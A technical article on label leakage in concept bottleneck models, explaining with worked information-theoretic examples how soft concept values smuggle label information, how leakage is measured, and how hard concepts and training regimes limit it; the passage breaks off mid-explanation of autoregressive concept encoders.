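# Label leakage in interpretable feature learning, and the regularisers meant to prevent it

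## How a learned feature comes to carry the label

Label leakage is a fault in interpretable machine learning in which a feature intended for human readers carries the answer that the model should be deriving from it. In ordinary supervised learning, a model receives an input, such as a photograph, an x-ray or a news article, and predicts a label, written Y, such as the species of a bird, the severity of arthritis or the topic of the article. Most modern models compute the label through many internal numbers that nobody can read. In interpretable feature learning, the model first computes a limited set of features that a person can understand, such as "the wing is black" or "the x-ray shows a bone spur", and then predicts the label from them. A doctor or an auditor can inspect these features to see what the prediction is based on.

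When a model predicts labels from named features that it learns, training adjusts every part of the model to get the labels right, including the part that computes the features. No feature predicts a label better than the label itself, so a feature can drift toward carrying the label while keeping its name, unless something in the training prevents it.

### The concept bottleneck model

Researchers have studied this most closely in the architecture from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A concept encoder, g, turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept named in advance by people. A label predictor, f, turns those numbers into a predicted label, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In one of the paper's two applications, the model predicts a four-level grade of osteoarthritis from a knee x-ray, and the concepts are ten clinical variables such as joint space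 narrowing and calcification. In the other, it predicts which of 200 species a bird belongs to from a photograph, and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes of the bird. Every training example comes with the true concepts c as well as the true label y.

Two losses measure the errors. L_C compares the predicted concepts with the annotated ones, and L_Y compares the predicted label with the true one. Koh and colleagues combine them in three ways:

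- Independent training fits g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from the true concepts and meets the encoder's output only at test time.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so the label predictor learns from predicted concepts.
- Joint training fits both parts at once to minimise λ·L_C(g(x), c) + L_Y(f(g(x)), y).

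The number λ sets the weight of the concepts relative to the label in joint training. At λ = 0, the concepts have no weight and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but leaves the label predictor unprepared for the noisy concepts it will receive in use, and sequential training removes that mismatch. Joint training often improves accuracy. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential one and 19.9% for the joint one, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. They suggest that joint training did better on the birds because it may modify the concepts to help predict the label. They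 used a λ of 0.01 for that result, which leaves a good deal of room for modification. On the knee x-rays, the regimes hardly differed.

Readable concepts also let a person intervene at test time by replacing a predicted concept with its true value, after which the label predictor recomputes its answer. When Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten knee concepts, the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. An intervention changes only a number inside the model. Correcting the value for swelling can therefore improve the prediction even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, in which case treating the swelling would leave the arthritis unchanged. All of this assumes that the model's value for swelling represents swelling.

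### Why joint training rewards a leak

The numbers that pass through the bottleneck can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft, usually a probability between 0 and 1. A soft value can carry information beyond its concept. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts cannot separate them. But the encoder can output a slightly higher probability for "fur" than for "tail" on every cat, and the reverse on every dog, and the label predictor can then tell them apart by comparing the two numbers. This distortion worsens the concept fit slightly but improves the label fit a great deal, so the joint loss goes down.

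In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) train models on two binary concepts, c1 and c2, and the label y = c1 OR c2, which is 1 unless both concepts are 0. If c1 and c2 are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a feature that encodes only c1 should carry about 0.31 bits of information about y.

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Here y equals 1 three times in four, so its uncertainty, or entropy H(y), is 0.811 bits. If c1 is 1, y must be 1 and no uncertainty remains, but if c1 is 0, y depends on the other coin and one full bit remains. The two cases are equally likely, so knowing c1 leaves 0.5 bits on average, and I(c1;y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. A feature that represents only c1 can carry at most that much information about the label.

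Now suppose that the encoder produces these values for c1 (the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic):

| c1 | c2 | y | Output for c1 | Output rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The rounded output matches c1 every time, so an accuracy check on c1 would find no errors. But the unrounded output is 0.1 exactly when y is 0, which is enough to determine the label. The feature carries the full 0.811 bits of information about the label, half a bit more than c1 itself does.

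Training can favour such a leaky encoder over a faithful one that outputs 0.1 when c1 is 0 and 0.9 when c1 is 1. Suppose c1 is the only concept in the bottleneck and both losses are cross-entropy in bits. The faithful encoder has a concept loss of 0.152, but even the best label predictor on top of it has a label loss of 0.5, because c1 leaves half a bit of uncertainty about y. The leaky encoder has a higher concept loss, 0.298, because 0.4 is a poor estimate of an absent concept, but with a suitable label predictor its label loss is zero. The joint losses are therefore 0.152λ + 0.5 for the faithful encoder and 0.298λ for the leaky one, so training favours the leaky encoder when λ is below about 3.4.

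Raising λ does not fully prevent leakage. If the encoder outputs 0.11 in the second row instead of 0.4, a sufficiently sharp label predictor can read the code as well as before, but the extra concept loss shrinks to 0.004 bits, so the leak lowers the total loss for λ up to about 124. In theory, the difference in outputs can be arbitrarily small, so no finite λ excludes every such code. Real networks cannot read arbitrarily small differences, and a larger λ does help them, though Parisini and colleagues found that it reduced leakage without eliminating it.

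Leakage can also occur without joint training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) correctly points out that independent and sequential training give the encoder no incentive to learn the label, since the label loss never reaches it. Havasi and colleagues nonetheless count sequential training among the regimes that leak. Both can be true, because an encoder can reveal extra information without being trained to do so. Suppose one marking on a bird partly hides another. An encoder that has never seen a label will be less certain about the hidden marking when the first is present, and a label predictor trained on the encoder's probabilities can infer the first marking from that uncertainty. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traces the problem to the flexibility of soft values, but warns that hard values may not eliminate it.

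### Task leakage and label paraphrase

The excess half-bit in the OR example is task leakage, which means that a feature's value carries more information about the label than its stated meaning does. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition as I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), where C is the true concept and Ĉ the model's version of it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much information the soft value adds about the label when the hard value is already known, I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c). For the feature c1 that is 0.5 − 0, again half a bit. The two calculations agree here because rounding the output recovers the true concept, but they can differ when the encoder gets concepts wrong.

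Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread through the body, but no concept covers that. During training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade value. A clinician who then corrects the grade also overwrites this hidden information, so the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to tumour grade.

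Label paraphrase is a different fault, in which the feature's definition restates the label in other words. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses the feature "mention of sports terminology" to decide whether a news article is about sports. People can apply that definition easily and will mostly agree with each other, but it explains nothing, and the bottleneck has become what the paper calls "a renamed classifier".

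They call this the dual of concept leakage, and a mutual information calculation shows why one test cannot catch both. Suppose half of the articles are about sports and the feature, correctly applied, always matches the label. The true concept and the model's version of it then each carry one bit about the label, so the excess is zero. Interventions also work well, because correcting the feature gives the model the label. The leak comes from what the feature's name describes, not from any mismatch between the name and the feature's values.

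A feature can be strongly connected to the label without being a paraphrase of it. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts directly when they assign the arthritis grade, so those concepts are bound to predict it well. But "there is a bone spur" is a narrower claim than "the arthritis is severe", and a doctor can check for a bone spur without having decided how severe the arthritis is. Distinguishing a narrow component of the label from a restatement of it is harder than the sports example suggests.

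The two faults are different from "training leakage", in which a language model's training data overlaps with the sample used to evaluate it. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) want researchers to rule out this overlap. The two faults are also different from a privacy breach, in which an outsider recovers labels that their owner wanted to keep secret.

### Missing concepts, side channels and shortcuts

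Concept incompleteness, one of three related problems that often occur in the same models, means that the named concepts do not contain everything needed to predict the label. Formally, I(Y;X|C) > 0, so the input still provides information about the label when all the concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". Incompleteness strengthens the incentive to leak. If c1 is the only concept in the OR task, a faithful model can reach at most 75% accuracy, while the leaky encoder in the table allows 100%. Completeness removes that particular incentive but does not rule out leakage, since Parisini and colleagues saw the feature for c1 pick up traces of c2 and y even in models that had both concepts.

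A side channel is a route by which information from the input reaches the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. Designers sometimes add one deliberately, giving the label predictor extra, unnamed numbers to make up for an incomplete set of concepts. This route is at least visible in the design, but Koh and colleagues point out that it may contain its own version of a concept, in which case a person who corrects the named value corrects only one of two copies.

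A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. To study shortcuts, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of background, and reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. A model that had learned to recognise a species by its forest path might then be tested on that species in a coffee shop. Leaked information, however, can remain predictive when conditions change. In the OR task, c2 really does determine the label and would still do so in new data, but the feature labelled c1 carries it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues for distinguishing leakage from shortcuts because shortcuts affect neural networks in general and already have a large literature.

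### Interpretability regularisers

An interpretability regulariser is a penalty, constraint or filter used in training or selection to keep features understandable. A penalty adds a term to the loss, so training minimises L_Y + μ·R, where R is larger for features that are harder to understand and μ sets the penalty's strength. The concept loss in joint training has this form, with R as the distance from human annotations. Other regularisers need no annotations. Koh and colleagues tested self-explaining neural networks, a 2018 design that has no list of concepts and relies on smoothness and diversity constraints. These require, roughly, that a feature not change sharply when the input barely changes and that different features not duplicate one another.

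A filter rejects features after the model has proposed them, without changing the loss. Wang and colleagues have two language models independently apply each proposed definition to the same texts. The researchers then compute Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two annotators that corrects for chance, and discard any definition that scores below 0.70.

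## How leakage was found in concept models and how it is measured

Many researchers who study concept bottleneck models consider any label information beyond a concept's meaning a defect. If "bone spur: 0.8" also encodes some other property of the x-ray, the reader sees only part of the basis for the grade and can't tell that anything is missing. Espinosa Zarlenga, who thinks leakage can be harmless, groups the arguments against it under interventions, interpretability and safety. Correcting a leaky concept can change the prediction for unrelated reasons, as in the tumour grade example; users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts; and the extra information may mislead the model when conditions change.

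A leaky model often predicts labels more accurately than a faithful one and can match its concept accuracy, so a developer who compares models on these two standard measures will tend to pick the leaky one. Detecting leakage under the strict view therefore requires other tests.

### Experiments from 2021

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, from May 2021, describes a simple test for leakage, which is to narrow the bottleneck to a single concept and measure how much worse the predictions get. The researchers trained knee x-ray models on one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", which predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept and never receives the x-ray. A model that passes on only information about its concept should do about as well as the oracle, or slightly worse because it sometimes gets the concept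 wrong.

The joint models did far better, with a typical error in the grade of 0.44 to 0.50, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracles. The choice of concept hardly mattered to the joint models. The best of them, with an error of 0.44, used one of the two concepts that were least informative when known exactly, for which the oracle's error was 0.80. Using all ten concepts lowered the joint error only to 0.42, but it lowered the oracle's error to 0.16.

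The paper describes the sequential models as similar to the oracles, but the sequential models had lower errors on nine of the ten concepts and equal errors on the other. The differences are small, at most 0.09. Still, a predicted concept should not be more useful than the true one, so the lower errors are an early sign that sequential training leaks too.

On the bird photographs, the researchers used saliency maps, which show how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. Maps from concepts to species showed that the joint model relied on different concepts from the oracle. The R² between its maps and the oracle's was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for the sequential model. Maps from pixels to concepts showed that predictions of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, while predictions of "leg color" did not depend on the leg.

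The annotations explain this better than the label does, because the independent models had the same problem and their encoders never received a label. In this version of the dataset, every bird of a species has the same 112 attribute values, so an encoder can get the leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of the bird. The researchers also acknowledge that saliency methods may not suit concept models, which makes the one-concept test the stronger evidence.

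*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* followed in June 2021 and showed that a sequential model can leak even when its concepts have no bearing on the task. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then trained an encoder to detect those two digits, and a separate network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two probabilities. The true value of both concepts is 0 for every image, so a classifier given the true values could not do better than 50%, but the network reached 69%.

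The paper's explanation is that a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Different digits lie at different distances, so the probability also indicates roughly where an image sits in the dataset. That position helps a lot in predicting whether the digit is odd or even, because the single direction along which the images vary most predicts this with 86% accuracy, and the output for "4" was strongly correlated with that direction (−0.72).

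Meaningless concepts leak as well. The researchers drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each "concept" as the side of a plane on which an image falls. They trained networks to tell odd from even digits using either the hard concept values or the encoder's soft ones:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
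| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received the pixels reached 99%. Enough soft concepts therefore pass on most of the information in the image, whatever the concepts mean. The hard column shows that many arbitrary facts about an image can together reveal a good deal about its label. The paper's warning about hard concepts is based on this column, but a hard value that equals the true value carries no excess information.

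Another experiment shows that a concept model's accuracy can overstate how much its concepts explain. In a toy dataset with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, and the raw inputs with 99.3%. A sequential concept model reached 95.9%, but its encoder had passed the inputs on with little change. Accuracy also depended on the network's design, falling to 89.5% when the researchers squeezed the encoder's outputs into the range from 0 to 1.

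Joint training on an incomplete concept set leaked even more. The label was 1 if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, and the model had only two of them. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The true values of the two concepts allowed an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed slot for the missing concept did not reliably move this information into the slot. Even with all three concepts in the bottleneck, each value predicted the others with an AUC above 0.6.

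The researchers also tested concept whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated. Uncorrelated features can still depend on one another, and in that test all three digit concepts could still be predicted from any of the features.

### Scores for the excess information

These experiments detect leakage by building special models or datasets. Parisini and colleagues wanted a number for any trained model. They distinguish task leakage, which they call concepts-task leakage, from interconcept leakage, where two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true ones do. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and predicted value ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage score is

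CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

Dividing the excess by the label's entropy expresses it as a fraction of the total information in the label. For the leaky feature in the OR example, the score is (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811, or about 0.62. If a predicted concept carries less information about the label than the true concept does, the score is 0, because this is poor concept learning, not leakage. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

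The interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Subtracting the true relationship matters because real concepts often occur together, as black wings and black tails do. In the OR example, the true concepts are independent, but the leaky value for c1 contains half a bit of information about c2. If the model predicts c2 faithfully as 0 or 1, the score for the pair is about 0.41.

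Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities with the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, because a real model's predicted values are continuous and the data are finite, which makes exact computation impossible. For each example, the estimator finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable separately. If the variables are unrelated, examples that are close on one are often far apart on the other, so these counts are large and the estimate is near zero.

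### How well the scores predict interventions

Parisini and colleagues checked the scores against what happens when a person corrects every concept. Their intervention score, S_int, is the accuracy of a label predictor trained separately on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor on those same concepts. A score of 0 means that the model uses the true concepts as well as it could, while a high score means that its label predictor depended on something they lack.

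The clearest case is a pair of models for 3dshapes, a dataset of images of simple coloured objects. Both had perfect concept and label accuracy to three decimal places. One had an S_int of 0.000, and the other, trained with a tenth of the weight on concepts, had 0.674. Replacing the second model's concept values with the true ones changed none of them after rounding, but reduced its accuracy by about two thirds. This is a strong argument for the strict view, because the models differed in their leakage scores but not in the usual metrics.

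The team then trained different kinds of models on eight datasets and measured the correlation between each leakage score and S_int. They included an older measure in the comparison, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) from 2023, which is computed by training extra networks to predict each concept from the model's value for another.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
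| Toy table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (simple shapes), unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird species | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL beats the older score, OIS, on all eight datasets. OIS is slightly ahead of ICL on three of them, although the paper says that both CTL and ICL beat OIS on every dataset. A more basic fault of OIS is that it gave clearly positive scores to independently trained hard models. These models should score zero, because they pass on only zeros and ones and their encoders never learn from the label. CTL and ICL stayed near zero for them.

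The correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions, one of only two real datasets, means that CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in S_int. The correlation may be low partly because S_int is an imperfect measure of leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that poor performance under intervention is sure evidence of leakage, but that good performance does not prove there is none. A better leakage score would therefore sometimes disagree with S_int, and the correlations cannot show which score is right in those cases.

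### Four causes

With the scores in hand, Parisini and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. They name four causes of leakage.

- **Weak concept supervision.** Raising λ helped only up to a point, and very large values made things worse. At a λ of 10 or more, models for the toy table reached 90% label accuracy in only three of five training runs, and leakage in some 3dshapes models climbed again.
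- **Over-expressive representations.** A yes-or-no concept needs one bit. Models that passed on logits, which are unbounded numbers, had a higher minimum of leakage than models that passed on probabilities, and raising λ helped them less.
- **Incomplete concepts.** The team removed many of the concepts, leaving 22 of 112 for the birds. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons.
- **A misspecified head.** The head is the label predictor. If it is too simple for the true rule that links concepts to labels, the encoder can do part of the work and pass the result along inside the concept values. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons with a linear head.

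The last cause is a problem for interpretability. People often choose a linear head so that they can read its weights, but the simpler head may only move the complexity into the concepts, where nobody can read it. However, the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. One of the three tasks, as printed, has a label of 1 when c1 + c2 + c3 − c1c2 is at least 2. This requires c3 and at least one of c1 and c2, which a linear head can represent exactly with the rule 2c3 + c1 + c2 ≥ 3. Yet a linear head reached only 68.7% on the true concepts, so something other than its linear form must have limited its performance.

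### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models (CEMs) take over-expressive representations furthest. Instead of one number per concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the input, one to stand for the concept being present and one for its being absent. It also predicts the probability that the concept is present, and uses this to mix the vectors:

ĉᵂ = p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. The concept loss applies only to the probability p, so the vectors can carry almost anything else about the input as long as p is right. The designers allowed this deliberately, so that models would stay accurate when the concept set is incomplete. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves the accuracy of CEMs essentially unchanged. Parisini and colleagues read this as evidence that the accuracy comes from the leak. Across their CEMs, label accuracy rose with the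 information that the vectors carried about the label, and did not follow concept accuracy.

Stronger concept supervision does not fix this. As λ rose, leakage in the probabilities fell, as in ordinary concept models, but the vectors came to carry more information about the other concepts. A developer who checked only the probabilities would think the problem was going away.

CEMs also make the intervention test less reliable. Training sets randomly chosen concept probabilities to their true values so that the model learns to respond to corrections. A correction selects the vector that matches the concept's true value, which Parisini and colleagues call the aligned vector. But the model computes that vector from the image, so it can contain information about the label as well as the concept. When a person confirms that a bird has black wings, the selected vector may also contain a good deal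 of information about the bird's species. Training can reward a model for making aligned vectors more informative about the label than unaligned ones, and Parisini and colleagues call the difference alignment leakage. They found it in the toy table and the bird data, but not in dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesions. Even without alignment leakage, a CEM can get a perfect S_int when both vectors leak label information. Good behaviour under intervention, usually the best evidence that a model uses its concepts, is therefore weak evidence for CEMs.

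### Other measures

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the conditional measure described earlier, I(y;ĉ|c), where ĉ is the full set of predicted concepts and c the full set of true ones. It estimates this with two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts alone and one that uses both the true and predicted concepts. The estimated leakage is the amount by which the second classifier's average log loss is lower than the first's.

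The conditional measure can give a very different result from CTL. Suppose the bottleneck in the OR example contains both concepts. Together they determine the label, so the predicted values add no information about it, and the conditional measure is zero however much information about c2 the predicted value for c1 contains. CTL still gives c1 a score of 0.62, which makes it more useful here to anyone who wants to correct one concept without disturbing another. But CTL can miss a leak that lies in a comparison between concepts, as in the "fur" and "tail" code for cats and dogs. If both values vary a lot from animal to animal, neither predicts the species well by itself, so CTL is close to zero. The conditional measure can detect the code because it uses both values together.

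Surplus accuracy is the amount by which a predictor given the model's concepts beats the best predictor given the true ones. Both 2021 papers used it informally, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns it into a score. The procedure ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. It trains two linear classifiers on the first few concepts, one with true values and one with predicted values, and records the gap in their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses). It then repeats this as it adds concepts. Starting with nearly irrelevant concepts makes sense because almost any success with them suggests leakage. The score's weakness is that it relies on linear classifiers. If the true rule is not linear, the classifier given the true concepts does worse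 than the best predictor would, and some of the gap reflects that rather than leakage.

In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) propose the Irrelevant Concept Contribution metric, which measures leakage as the support that a decision receives from concepts irrelevant to it. They call it the first metric to quantify leakage directly, though the 2023 impurity score seems to contradict this. Their metric is still different because it measures leakage in the decision, and a concept value can contain extra information that the label predictor never uses. They also report that models can match the best image classification results on common datasets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the decision, which would mean that high accuracy does not always require leakage.

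### Why a near-zero score can mislead

The difference between what concepts contain and what the model uses is easiest to see in a synthetic benchmark. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate images of cartoon robots and use a known rule to assign each robot to one of two types based on its body parts. In one version, the models learn 12 concepts that an annotator might list after looking at the training images. These include six foot shapes, but the test images contain ten. The rule depends on whether a foot is pointy or flat, which none of the concepts describes directly.

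The team computed CTL and ICL for four designs, including two not yet discussed: a probabilistic model (ProbCBM), which represents each concept as a distribution, and an energy-based model (ECBM), which trains concept detection and label prediction together. In a separate test, the team intervened on each model by rounding its own concept predictions to 0 or 1 and feeding them back as if they were corrections. This does not change whether a concept is predicted to be present or absent, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model was using something else in the concept's representation, or was not using the concepts at all.

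| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM gets nearly perfect leakage scores because, before any intervention, it predicts the label from the image and not from the concepts. Its concept values contain little leaked information, but they also tell a reader little about why the model made its prediction. Once someone intervenes, the model predicts from the concepts instead, and its accuracy falls. Any model with a side channel could get a similarly misleading score, since a score computed on the named concepts doesn't measure information that reaches the label without passing through them.

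The standard model's concept predictions, by contrast, contain some excess information about the label, but rounding them does not lower label accuracy, so the label predictor was not relying on the excess. A positive score shows that the information is available, but a further test is needed to establish whether the model uses it.

The rounding in the own-answers test also removes genuine uncertainty, such as the difference between a probability of 0.6 and one of 0.99, and the test covers only robots whose predicted type is likely to change under intervention. The drop is therefore more useful as a warning of leakage than as a measure of it.

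Leaked information may be present in a form that the model cannot use. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet, and it distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the robots with unfamiliar feet, depending on the training run. The CEM's label predictor, which was also trained only on familiar feet, made little use of the information.

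The most damaging results come from label-free models, whose concepts nobody annotated by hand. These models get their concept values from CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. Skirzyński and colleagues trained one on photographs of 25 bird species, and it identified 84.8% of them correctly. When they corrected every concept, accuracy fell to 44.5%. The same correction raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. The bird results come from a single training run, but the results on the robots were similar. There, for label-free models with concepts written by a language model, accuracy fell by 7.8 points whether the concept values were replaced with the true values or with the label-free model's own rounded answers. Accuracy fell because any replacement, correct or not, removed information the model relied on.

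### Estimation error

All of these measures are estimates, and their errors may be as large as the leaks. Espinosa Zarlenga makes the general point that concept representations are usually continuous and often have many dimensions, so researchers can only estimate their information content or find a proxy for it.

The errors can also be systematic. Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues do not compute CTL for a CEM's vectors, which would require subtracting an estimate for a single true value from an estimate for a 16-dimensional vector. They instead compare the vectors of different CEMs, which shows which model carries more information but not how much of it is excess. The maximum in their formulas also introduces bias. If a model has no leakage, its estimates should fall on both sides of zero, but the maximum replaces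 the negative ones with zero, so the average is too high. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, so ICL is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only for discrete values.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true leakage. Some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity but can happen when the classifier with more inputs predicts worse than the one with fewer. The results depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable, while estimates from random forests were often negative or barely changed with the leakage. The measure can also overestimate leakage. If the classifier that receives only the true concepts is too weak to learn the rule, the predicted concepts may appear to add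 information when they only make the rule easier to learn.

The scores are still useful, but these problems limit how far one can trust them. Parisini and colleagues recommend comparing models instead of interpreting a single number. By their criterion, one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. The robot benchmark's leakage scores come from one training run and have no error margins, so they cannot show by this criterion whether ProbCBM leaks more than the CEM. The gap between ECBM and the other models is much larger, and ECBM's design explains it.

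The remaining problem is that CTL, ICL and the conditional measure all need the true concept values as a baseline, and a better estimator would not remove that need. Label-free models exist largely because those annotations are expensive. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing such models on datasets that people have already annotated, using the annotated concepts as the bottleneck.

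## Penalties and training rules that limit what a feature can carry

Leakage happens when the concept values contain information beyond the concepts and the label predictor learns to use it. Researchers try to prevent one or the other by rounding the values, training the two parts of the model separately, or adding a penalty to the loss. Removing leakage usually lowers accuracy, and much of the research is about limiting that drop.

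### Hard concepts and independent training

In the OR example, the leaky encoder revealed the label through the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. Soft values allow this with little increase in concept loss because the differences can be tiny. Rounding turns both values into 0, so the label predictor receives the same value in both cases. The encoder could still signal the second case by outputting a 1, but that would be the wrong value for c1, which raises the concept loss and shows up in an accuracy check.

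Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning to decode extra information in the concept values. The predictor is trained on the true concepts, which are all 0 or 1, so it cannot learn that 0.4 means something different from 0.1. If the finished model passes on soft values, they may still contain extra information and shift the prediction slightly.

The hard model of Havasi and colleagues combines the two. To predict a label, it draws many sets of zeros and ones according to the encoder's probabilities, makes a prediction from each set, and averages the predictions. The researchers compared it with soft models on the bird photographs and hospital records. The hospital task is to use a patient's vital signs to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, with 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The concept columns below give the percentage of examples for which a model got every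 concept right.

| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The soft joint model with λ = 0.01 named the right species for 82% of the birds, yet it got all 112 attributes right for about one bird in a thousand. The plain hard model avoids this, but its label accuracy is 1.4 points lower than the best soft model's on the hospital records and 3.2 points lower on the birds.

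The bird figures probably understate how much label accuracy is lost by using hard concepts. The hard encoder got all the concepts right for 68.0% of birds, and the soft independent encoder for 48.1%. Leakage cannot explain this difference, because the two encoders have the same training objective. Training length may explain it, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On the hospital records, where training lengths matched, the two concept accuracies are identical. The hard model also had a two-layer label predictor, while the soft models had a linear one. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained these designs for 100 passes each and found a larger gap, with their hard independent model identifying 64.4% of the birds and the soft joint model 70.8%.

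Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep that uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the encoder and repeats the prediction many times. They rounded each result and averaged the zeros and ones. On the odd-or-even digit test with uninformative concepts, accuracy stayed at 50%, as it should, while averaging unrounded values let label information leak again and raised accuracy to 65%.

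On an artificial dataset where uncertainty about the concept indicates the label, the method raised accuracy from 52% to 95%. Lockhart and colleagues count this as a legitimate use of uncertainty, but it is still task leakage, because the averaged value carries far more label information than the hard concept, which barely predicts the label.

### Autoregressive concepts and a side channel

Havasi and colleagues attributed the hard model's lower accuracy to its inability to represent relationships among the concepts and to information missing from the concept set. Soft models had compensated for both through leakage.

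An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show fur or scales, but never both. Separate predictions give each concept a probability of 0.5, so a hard model that draws them independently will get "both" a quarter of the time and "neither" another quarter. An autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, using the image and the concepts it has already drawn:

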